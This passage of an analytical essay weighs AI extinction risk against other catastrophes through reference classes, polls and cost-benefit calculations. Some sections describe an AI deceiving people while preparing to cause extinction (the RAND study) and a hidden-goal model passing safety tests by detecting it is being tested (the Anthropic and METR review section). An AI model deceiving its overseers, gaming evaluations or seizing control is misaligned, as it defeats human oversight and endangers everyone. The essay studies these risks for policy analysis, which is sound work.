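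Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe has no clear baseline. Astronomers can state the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it, and climate researchers can describe a world without climate policy. But AI companies normally try to make their products do what users want in order to sell them, so a future without any safety work is unrealistic. Two forecasters can therefore give different probabilities because one assumes much more safety work than the other.

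### Electricity and nuclear weapons

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as "normal technology" and compared it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. Factories had electric motors by the end of the nineteenth century, but productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around them. On this view, AI's abilities may improve fast, but hospitals, banks and governments will adopt it slowly and have time to correct mistakes.

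The comparison passes the causal test fairly well for economic change, because organizations still have to rearrange their work. It does less well for harms that don't require wide adoption. One person could use AI to help make a pathogen, and a company could lose control of a system it uses only in its own research. Even if AI is a normal technology, the estimated chance of catastrophe isn't zero. If two dozen technologies have been as broadly useful as electricity and none caused a catastrophe, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula gives the next one a 2% chance of causing one.

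People who are more worried about AI often prefer to compare it with nuclear weapons. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. With both AI and nuclear weapons, a few rivals raced to develop something dangerous, each afraid that another would develop it first, so the history of nuclear weapons is useful evidence about how governments behave under such pressure.

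The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker evidence about how AI itself would cause harm. A bomb has no goals and can't copy itself. Making one takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, whereas someone who steals an AI model can copy it in hours. Training the largest models takes advanced chips, which are a similar bottleneck, but running a finished model takes far fewer. AI also has many peaceful uses that states and companies don't want to give up.

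Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how well scientists can calculate the risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated how much energy the reaction would produce and how quickly it would lose that energy, and concluded that it would die out. AI researchers have no equations for making a similar calculation about a system more capable than themselves.

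The eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers show that people can live with a very dangerous technology for a while when they control when it is used. People sometimes cite this record as reassurance about AI, but part of the fear about AI is that people would lose that control.

### Testing the routes to extinction

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, asked whether AI could deliberately cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or "malicious geoengineering", meaning an attempt to make the climate unlivable. They looked for a limit that would make each route impossible, and did not estimate probabilities.

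They thought nuclear war would probably fall short of extinction, even if an AI could set off every warhead, because there are too many people, spread too widely. Pathogens were harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 820,000 alive, so an AI would also have to reach isolated groups. The most plausible geoengineering method was to produce huge amounts of industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

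The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to deceive people while it prepared, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Most routes to extinction would also take long enough for people to notice and respond.

These conditions are more useful than an average over car recalls and gorillas because people can watch for them. But the study examined only three routes, so it can't rule out a fourth. It also covered only intentional extinction, which excludes an AI that took permanent control and left everyone alive.

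### Accumulative risk

Most of these comparisons assume a single decisive event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes that kind of risk from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses in a crisis it would otherwise have survived. In her scenario, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society by eroding trust in institutions.

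The accumulative scenario resembles climate change much more than an asteroid impact. Many actors each add a little harm, and the total could become irreversible before anyone agrees that a catastrophe has begun. A threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years would miss most of this process, as it does with climate change.

Climate researchers can measure carbon dioxide in the air and use physics to estimate the warming it will cause, but nobody has an agreed measure of how much AI has weakened society, or knows whether the harms would reinforce each other. Some of the harms may be offset, since people can use AI to find security flaws before criminals do. Past societies have often survived propaganda, mass unemployment and falling trust in government, so studying only the collapses would repeat the error of leaving out the survivors.

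The accumulative scenario is therefore hard to quantify, but it is useful for deciding what to count. One incident that kills nobody is nearly useless for extrapolating to eight billion deaths, but a thousand of them could be good evidence that institutions are weakening, if someone tracked the institutions too.

### What evidence about current systems adds

The inside view has one advantage over all these classes because people can test existing AI systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than an earlier model on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's point that Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. He also quotes Anthropic's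 chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had seen concerning results in tests of how much its models help people with biological weapons, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

These findings are relevant to particular steps that could lead to disaster. Progress toward automated research makes a sudden jump in AI ability more plausible, so the extinction of the American megafauna becomes a slightly better comparison. AI help with biological weapons is relevant to the risk of a disaster caused by a pathogen, whether or not the AI has goals of its own.

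In August 2026 Anthropic assessed the danger from its own models, including the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

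In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written on behalf of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

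A calculation with invented numbers shows why a model's limited ability can lower the estimated risk more than good behavior in tests does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. A harmless model passes the behavior tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 70% of the time because it often detects that it is being tested. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 5% to 3.7%. But if a dangerous model would have a 1% chance of succeeding at anything catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe falls from 5% to 0.05%, although this reduction lasts only until someone builds a more capable model.

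Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access when it later investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

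Outsiders can check only part of that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, astronomers around the world could recalculate the orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4 from the same observations.

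The inside view also relies on reference classes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of the company's experience with earlier Claude models. Those models are a much closer match than gorillas or cars, since the same company built them in similar ways. The comparison's weak point is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. If earlier models behaved well because they couldn't hide anything, their record is poor evidence about a model that can.

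## What the comparisons imply for the priority of AI risk

The best-known comparison between AI and other disasters is a single sentence, with no numbers, that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. More than 350 researchers, executives and public figures signed it, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

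### What "alongside" claims

The research organization Rethink Priorities pointed out in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that people may read the statement's word "alongside" in different ways. It could mean that AI risk is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs to roughly the same class, or only that it deserves a place in a wider portfolio of risks. The portfolio reading is the easiest to defend, and it commits a signatory to very little.

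The sentence compares risks of unequal severity, because it lists *extinction* from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, most of which would leave nearly everyone alive. A person who thought extinction from AI was a hundred times less likely than a nuclear war could still sign, because extinction would be so much worse. Signing implies only that the chance of extinction from AI is too high to ignore and that someone should act. It doesn't imply who should act, how, or what they should give up to do so.

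The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim in its headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". By the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the headline understated the risk from AI, since both groups had considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used pandemics as an example of a neglected risk, saying that the public was not paying attention to them before COVID-19. He described nuclear war as a risk that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce, and asked for the same effort on AI. Both comparisons are about how governments respond to a danger and are not evidence of how likely AI is to cause one.

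The statement on AI extinction risk doesn't name climate change, though "such as" leaves room for it. Supporters debated the omission under *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a forum post announcing the statement. One commenter was surprised, because they thought climate was the one major risk the world was handling well. Giving AI the same attention as pandemics and nuclear war, in their view, would not be very reassuring. Others were glad of the omission because they thought AI involved fewer actors and more sudden dangers than climate change. They also expected that naming climate change would draw attacks from the American left, which might conclude that the signatories cared too little about the climate, and from the right, which might conclude that AI risk was just as political.

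These were the commenters' reasons, and the organizers may have had others for leaving out climate change. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the nuclear winter researcher Alan Robock signed anyway. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* quotes a critic who objected to putting AI on the same level as "climate change and pandemics", although the sentence doesn't mention climate change.

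### Polls that used the same words

Pollsters have asked several groups about the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and compared the answers with earlier polls. Rethink Priorities had also run a poll.

| People asked | Date | Agreed |
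|---|---|---|
| American public (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people afterward | March 2026 | 96% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend, and Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, so those two figures are weak evidence of public opinion. The gap between 59% and 70% is harder to explain, because both polls sampled Americans in the same year. That gap is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

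Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Younger opponents gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%). Some objected to the comparison itself. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person might still support action on AI, so the comparison may have reduced agreement with the statement.

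Support for making a risk a priority shrinks when people have to choose between issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view without ranking AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. People who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a top issue. In Britain, Rethink Priorities estimates that 9% of adults would name AI as a major risk, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics.

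People answer differently again when asked whether they are worried. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Anyone who cites a poll to show that the public does or doesn't consider AI a priority should therefore state the question that was asked.

### The full priority argument

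Neither a signature nor a poll can show how much to spend. For that, an analyst needs an estimate of what the money would achieve:

expected lives saved per dollar = deaths × probability × share of the risk removed ÷ cost

The priority of a risk depends partly on how much is already spent on it, because the first few million dollars usually achieve more than the same amount added to a large program. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) argues that people are putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far fewer into making it safe. If so, some cheap and useful work probably remains undone, though a budget can also be small because nobody knows what would help.

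| Step | What a reference class can contribute |
|---|---|
| Severity | Something: past disasters show how tolls vary, but none was an extinction or a permanent loss of control |
| Probability | Rough limits, which vary greatly with the class |
| Share of the risk removed | Something in principle: the record of past safety programs |
| Cost | A fair amount: the budgets and overruns of similar programs |
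| Existing effort | Little: analysts can count current spending directly |

Most of the argument over reference classes has been about probability, and the choice of class greatly changes the expected death toll. For example, priors of 0.03% and 4% for extinction from AI over about fifty years are both well inside the range that the comparisons for AI produced. With 8.2 billion people alive, the lower prior gives about 2.5 million expected deaths and the higher gives about 330 million. The table adds a hypothetical $10 billion safety program.

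| | Prior of 0.03% | Prior of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2.5 million | 330 million |
| Cost per life if the program removes 1% of the risk | $400,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost per life if it removes 0.01% of the risk | $40 million | $300,000 |

American officials value a life at around $10 million, so they should fund the more effective program under either prior. But a donor who can save a life for about $5,000 by paying for mosquito nets should prefer the nets if the prior is 0.03% and the AI program if it is 4%. A program can therefore be well worth its cost without being the best use of the money, and it would be a top priority only if it were the best use. If the program removes just 0.01% of the risk, even the officials should fund it only under the higher prior.

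The priority of AI risk depends almost as much on the program's effectiveness as on the prior, and people have even less evidence about effectiveness. The asteroid surveys show how much a well-designed program can do, since they cut the estimated risk of a large impact about twentyfold just by tracking asteroids, without deflecting any. Tests of current AI models give some warning, but they can't rule out a danger decades ahead the way orbit calculations can for asteroids.

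### Jones's calculation and the COVID-19 benchmark

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so he suggests that a similar investment might be worthwhile.

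He supports this with a second calculation:

1. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million.
2. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.
3. If the danger is spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

Jones also built a model in which spending lowers the risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even if people gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of the results, gives 5.9% of GDP if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

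The pandemic benchmark is less supportive than it looks, because it implies a much lower value per life than the $10 million figure does. Americans gave up 4% of one year's GDP, or roughly $2,600 each, to avoid a 0.3% risk of death, which is about $850,000 per expected death avoided. If that was worth it, avoiding a 1% risk is worth about 13% of one year's GDP. Spread over two decades, that is 0.7% a year, about a seventh of Jones's 5%.

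That price may be too low. More than a million Americans died of COVID-19 despite the precautions, so the 4% bought only partial protection. If the 4% averted a 0.1% risk, the price per life triples. The disease also killed mostly older people, who had fewer years left to lose, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

Nobody voted to give up the 4%, either. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whose work Jones cites, studied visits to American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 of those. Most people stayed home because they were afraid. Their behavior is still evidence of what they would give up for safety, perhaps better evidence than a law would be. But they could see the hospitals filling up, and they knew avoiding crowds would help. A person worried about AI has no equally obvious precaution.

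Another weakness of the $10 million figure is that it comes from studies of risks much smaller than the 1% in Jones's example. Few people could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, however much they wanted to live. His model is a better guide than the multiplication because it can account for each further sacrifice being harder to bear than the last.

The 5% figure also depends on the money removing the whole risk. If it removed a tenth, the justified amount would fall to 0.5% of GDP. The result depends even more on the prior. Using the same $10 million per life over fifty years, a 0.03% risk justifies spending at most $60 per American per year, or 0.07% of GDP, while a 4% risk justifies at most $8,000, or about 9%. Nationwide, the lower amount still comes to $20 billion a year for removing the risk entirely, or $200 million for removing 1% of it.

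### The case without future generations

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter enormously, often argue that extinction risks deserve high priority because of all the people who might live later. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2023 chapter, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument demands too much. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives in expectation, and a government following the argument should be willing to impoverish its own citizens to achieve that reduction. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument.

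Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending. If a set of policies lowered the chance that all 340 million Americans die by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion to people alive now. They would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people, which is probably more than nothing but much less than longtermists would ask for.

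Some critics think this gives up too much. Many people who have never heard of longtermism would consider it especially terrible for one generation to end everything that earlier ones had built, and a count of deaths leaves that out. Still, the narrower case has a practical advantage, because people can accept it without first agreeing about ethics, though they have to agree roughly on how likely the catastrophe is and how far the policies would reduce it. Since Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to nuclear war, pandemics and AI, their argument supports precautions against all three and doesn't by itself make AI the top priority.

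### When averting both catastrophes is a mistake

Averting every catastrophe in a portfolio can also be a mistake if each is very expensive to avert. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert all of them, even when averting each one on its own is worth more than it costs.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a later date unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption at that date. Consumption is 1 today. It will be 1 later if people avert both catastrophes, 0.5 if they avert one and 0.25 if they avert neither. As in Weitzman's examples, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to people who have half as much. Welfare then depends on a simple score, in which lower is better:

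score = 1 ÷ (consumption today) + 1 ÷ (consumption later)

Averting a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption at both dates. Paying a share *w* therefore divides the score by 1 − *w*.

| Choice | Score if averting is free | Score if each costs 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Avert one | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 ÷ 0.65 = 4.62 |
| Avert both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 ÷ 0.65² = 4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe, because 3 ÷ 0.6 brings the score back to 5, and up to 60% to avert both, because 2 ÷ 0.4 also equals 5. If averting each one costs 35%, the best choice is to avert exactly one, even though averting either alone is worth 40%.

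Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It also removes half of the danger they faced at the later date. Averting the other catastrophe is then worth only a third of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs. If averting each cost 30%, averting both would be best.

Starting with the worst catastrophe isn't always the best plan. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes, where averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If people could avert only one, they should choose that one, but the best plan overall is to avert the other two and leave the first.

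Whether a government must choose between reducing AI risk and limiting climate change depends on how much of the economy each policy would take. Suppose reducing AI risk costs 1% of consumption and cutting emissions costs 2%. Paying for both leaves 97.02% of consumption, close to the 97% that adding the two costs would give, so people can judge each policy on its own merits. Martin and Pindyck accept this ordinary rule for a small number of small projects. A government in this position does not need to decide which risk is the priority. It does face that choice if the policies are a very rapid end to fossil fuels and a long halt to AI development, each costing a large share of income.

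The example also covers only catastrophes that make people poorer. There, the threat of one raises the value of averting the other. People would pay 40% to avert a catastrophe when they also face the other, but 33% if it were the only one. The threat of extinction instead lowers the value of averting other catastrophes. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2070, there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to benefit from a cooler climate after that date. A high enough estimate of AI risk would therefore slightly weaken the case for climate policies whose benefits come late, though a 0.03% risk would make no practical difference.

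Policies can also overlap. Martin and Pindyck note that preventing nuclear terrorism might help prevent bioterrorism. Similarly, a system that detects new diseases early would help against both natural pandemics and pathogens designed with AI. Charging its whole cost to one of these risks would make that risk look too expensive to address.

### Pascal's mugging

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that if extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future lives, it must be everyone's top priority at all times, however small its probability. Their objection is similar to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can always raise the promised reward until even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh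 the money.

This is a good objection to arguments that rely on enormous numbers of future people. It has much less force against Jones or against Shulman and Thornley, who count only the living. A 4% chance of death is far higher than the odds in the mugger's offer, and even 0.03% is within the range of risks that people insure against. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognize this, since they say that even without extinction, a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures. They object instead that nobody has a sound basis for the 1%.

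The relevant probability is the chance that a particular action prevents extinction. If the risk is 0.03% and a program removes 1% of it, the program has a 3 in a million chance of saving everyone. Governments spend money to prevent airline accidents that are rarer than that per flight, but they can check whether the spending works. With smaller effects, it is hard to tell whether an action helps at all. A regulation might have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, for example by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. Multiplying both chances by billions of lives doesn't show whether the regulation would do more good than harm, because nobody knows which chance is larger.

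Weitzman capped the loss, which rules out absurd payments such as $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that will almost certainly miss. But a cap can't show whether a regulation would do more good than harm.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the 2023 statement and argue that it would be foolish to ignore such warnings even if they are probably unfounded. They also point out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, giving the example of viruses before modern medicine. But many imagined dangers that were equally hard to conceive of never appeared. A warning that is "probably unfounded" could have a 40% chance of being right or a 0.001% chance. The argument works at 40%, but at some lower probability it becomes a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a huge loss is used to justify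 almost any demand.

### Costly policies and disputed numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Their example is restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and change. This would burden particular companies and users, who could fairly ask for a justification.

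People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the 2022 tournament, the highest quarter of the AI experts' estimates were at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'. People also disagree about how to interpret a given estimate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she thought the chance of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would only call someone an optimist if their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

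The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers whether a passenger would permit a risk. A taxi driver, annoyed by a rising drawbridge, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the driver, you and the two family members in the back seat. You would refuse, and the driver would have no right to go ahead anyway. By the same reasoning, a company that exposes everyone to a risk of death must justify doing so at least as much as a government must justify stopping it.

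The taxi comparison assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, because everyone in the taxi accepts the 1% estimate. The benefit of the ride is also trivial, and the passengers might decide differently if they were rushing someone to the hospital. Even so, the example shows that leaving AI companies alone is not a neutral choice. Either choice imposes something on other people, and the disagreement is about who should have to prove their case first.

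Governments can act legitimately without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept regulating reactors after it gave up its estimate of their overall risk, because it could still show that certain pumps and valves mattered for safety. An AI regulator could require a company to fix a flaw that testers had found without estimating the chance of extinction. A ban on training larger models is harder to defend this way, because its main justification is a danger that no test has yet shown.

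### Diverted attention

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the more pressing risks. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports critics' concerns about biased algorithms, exploited workers and energy use. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers should address the urgent problems first because their resources are limited.

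*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a sharper version of this argument. It argues that a person misusing AI could do whatever damage people fear from a rogue system, and much sooner. It adds that technology has mostly been dangerous when those who control it use it to gain wealth and power, and that the executives who signed the statement are best placed to do that.

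In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped write the statement and collect signatures, reply that present and future harms share causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition pushes companies to release it before checking it. An algorithm in one American health system, for instance, used past spending to estimate medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them less care than they needed. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more money for safety research, which could help with both kinds of harm. They acknowledge that the two sometimes need different work, which then competes for money.

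The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 participants published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

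This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about legislators and funders. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects. Researchers would have to follow agendas and grants over several years to test whether one risk distracts legislators and funders from another.

### Measures worth taking across the range

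Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense under many estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends funding research to reduce uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures designed to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

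Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease-detection network costs $1 billion a year and saves 150 people a year from natural outbreaks. At $10 million a life, it is worth $1.5 billion a year even if nobody ever uses AI to make a pathogen, so a government can decide to build it without choosing a prior. Suppose also that a pause in AI development costs the world $5 trillion and removes a tenth of the extinction risk. The pause would cost about $20 million per expected life saved with a prior of 0.03%, and about $150,000 with a prior of 4%. At $10 million a life, it is worth its cost only under the higher prior, so a government deciding on a pause cannot avoid the dispute over the prior.

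One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is *high*. Their rule does not ensure this. Disease detection, audits and better cybersecurity easily satisfy the rule because they are harmless at any level of risk, but if the risk is 4%, a government that adopted only these might do far too little.

Some measures partly fill the gap because they require little now and make stronger action possible later. If officials already know who is training the largest models and on what computers, they can enforce a limit within weeks of deciding on one. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint research on AI safety between the United States and China could succeed even if wider agreements fail, and whichever country first built a superhuman system would then have a better chance of controlling it. Such research would be useful if the risk is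 4%, and it requires little enough to be acceptable even if the risk is 0.03%.

Preparation is worth more if evidence arrives in time to act on it. People took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and *Managing AI Risks* warns that decades could be too long for AI. Evidence also may not bring agreement, since the worried and skeptical forecasters in the 2024 study expected nothing before 2030 to narrow their differences much. A government that plans to wait for agreement should therefore decide in advance what it will do if agreement never comes.
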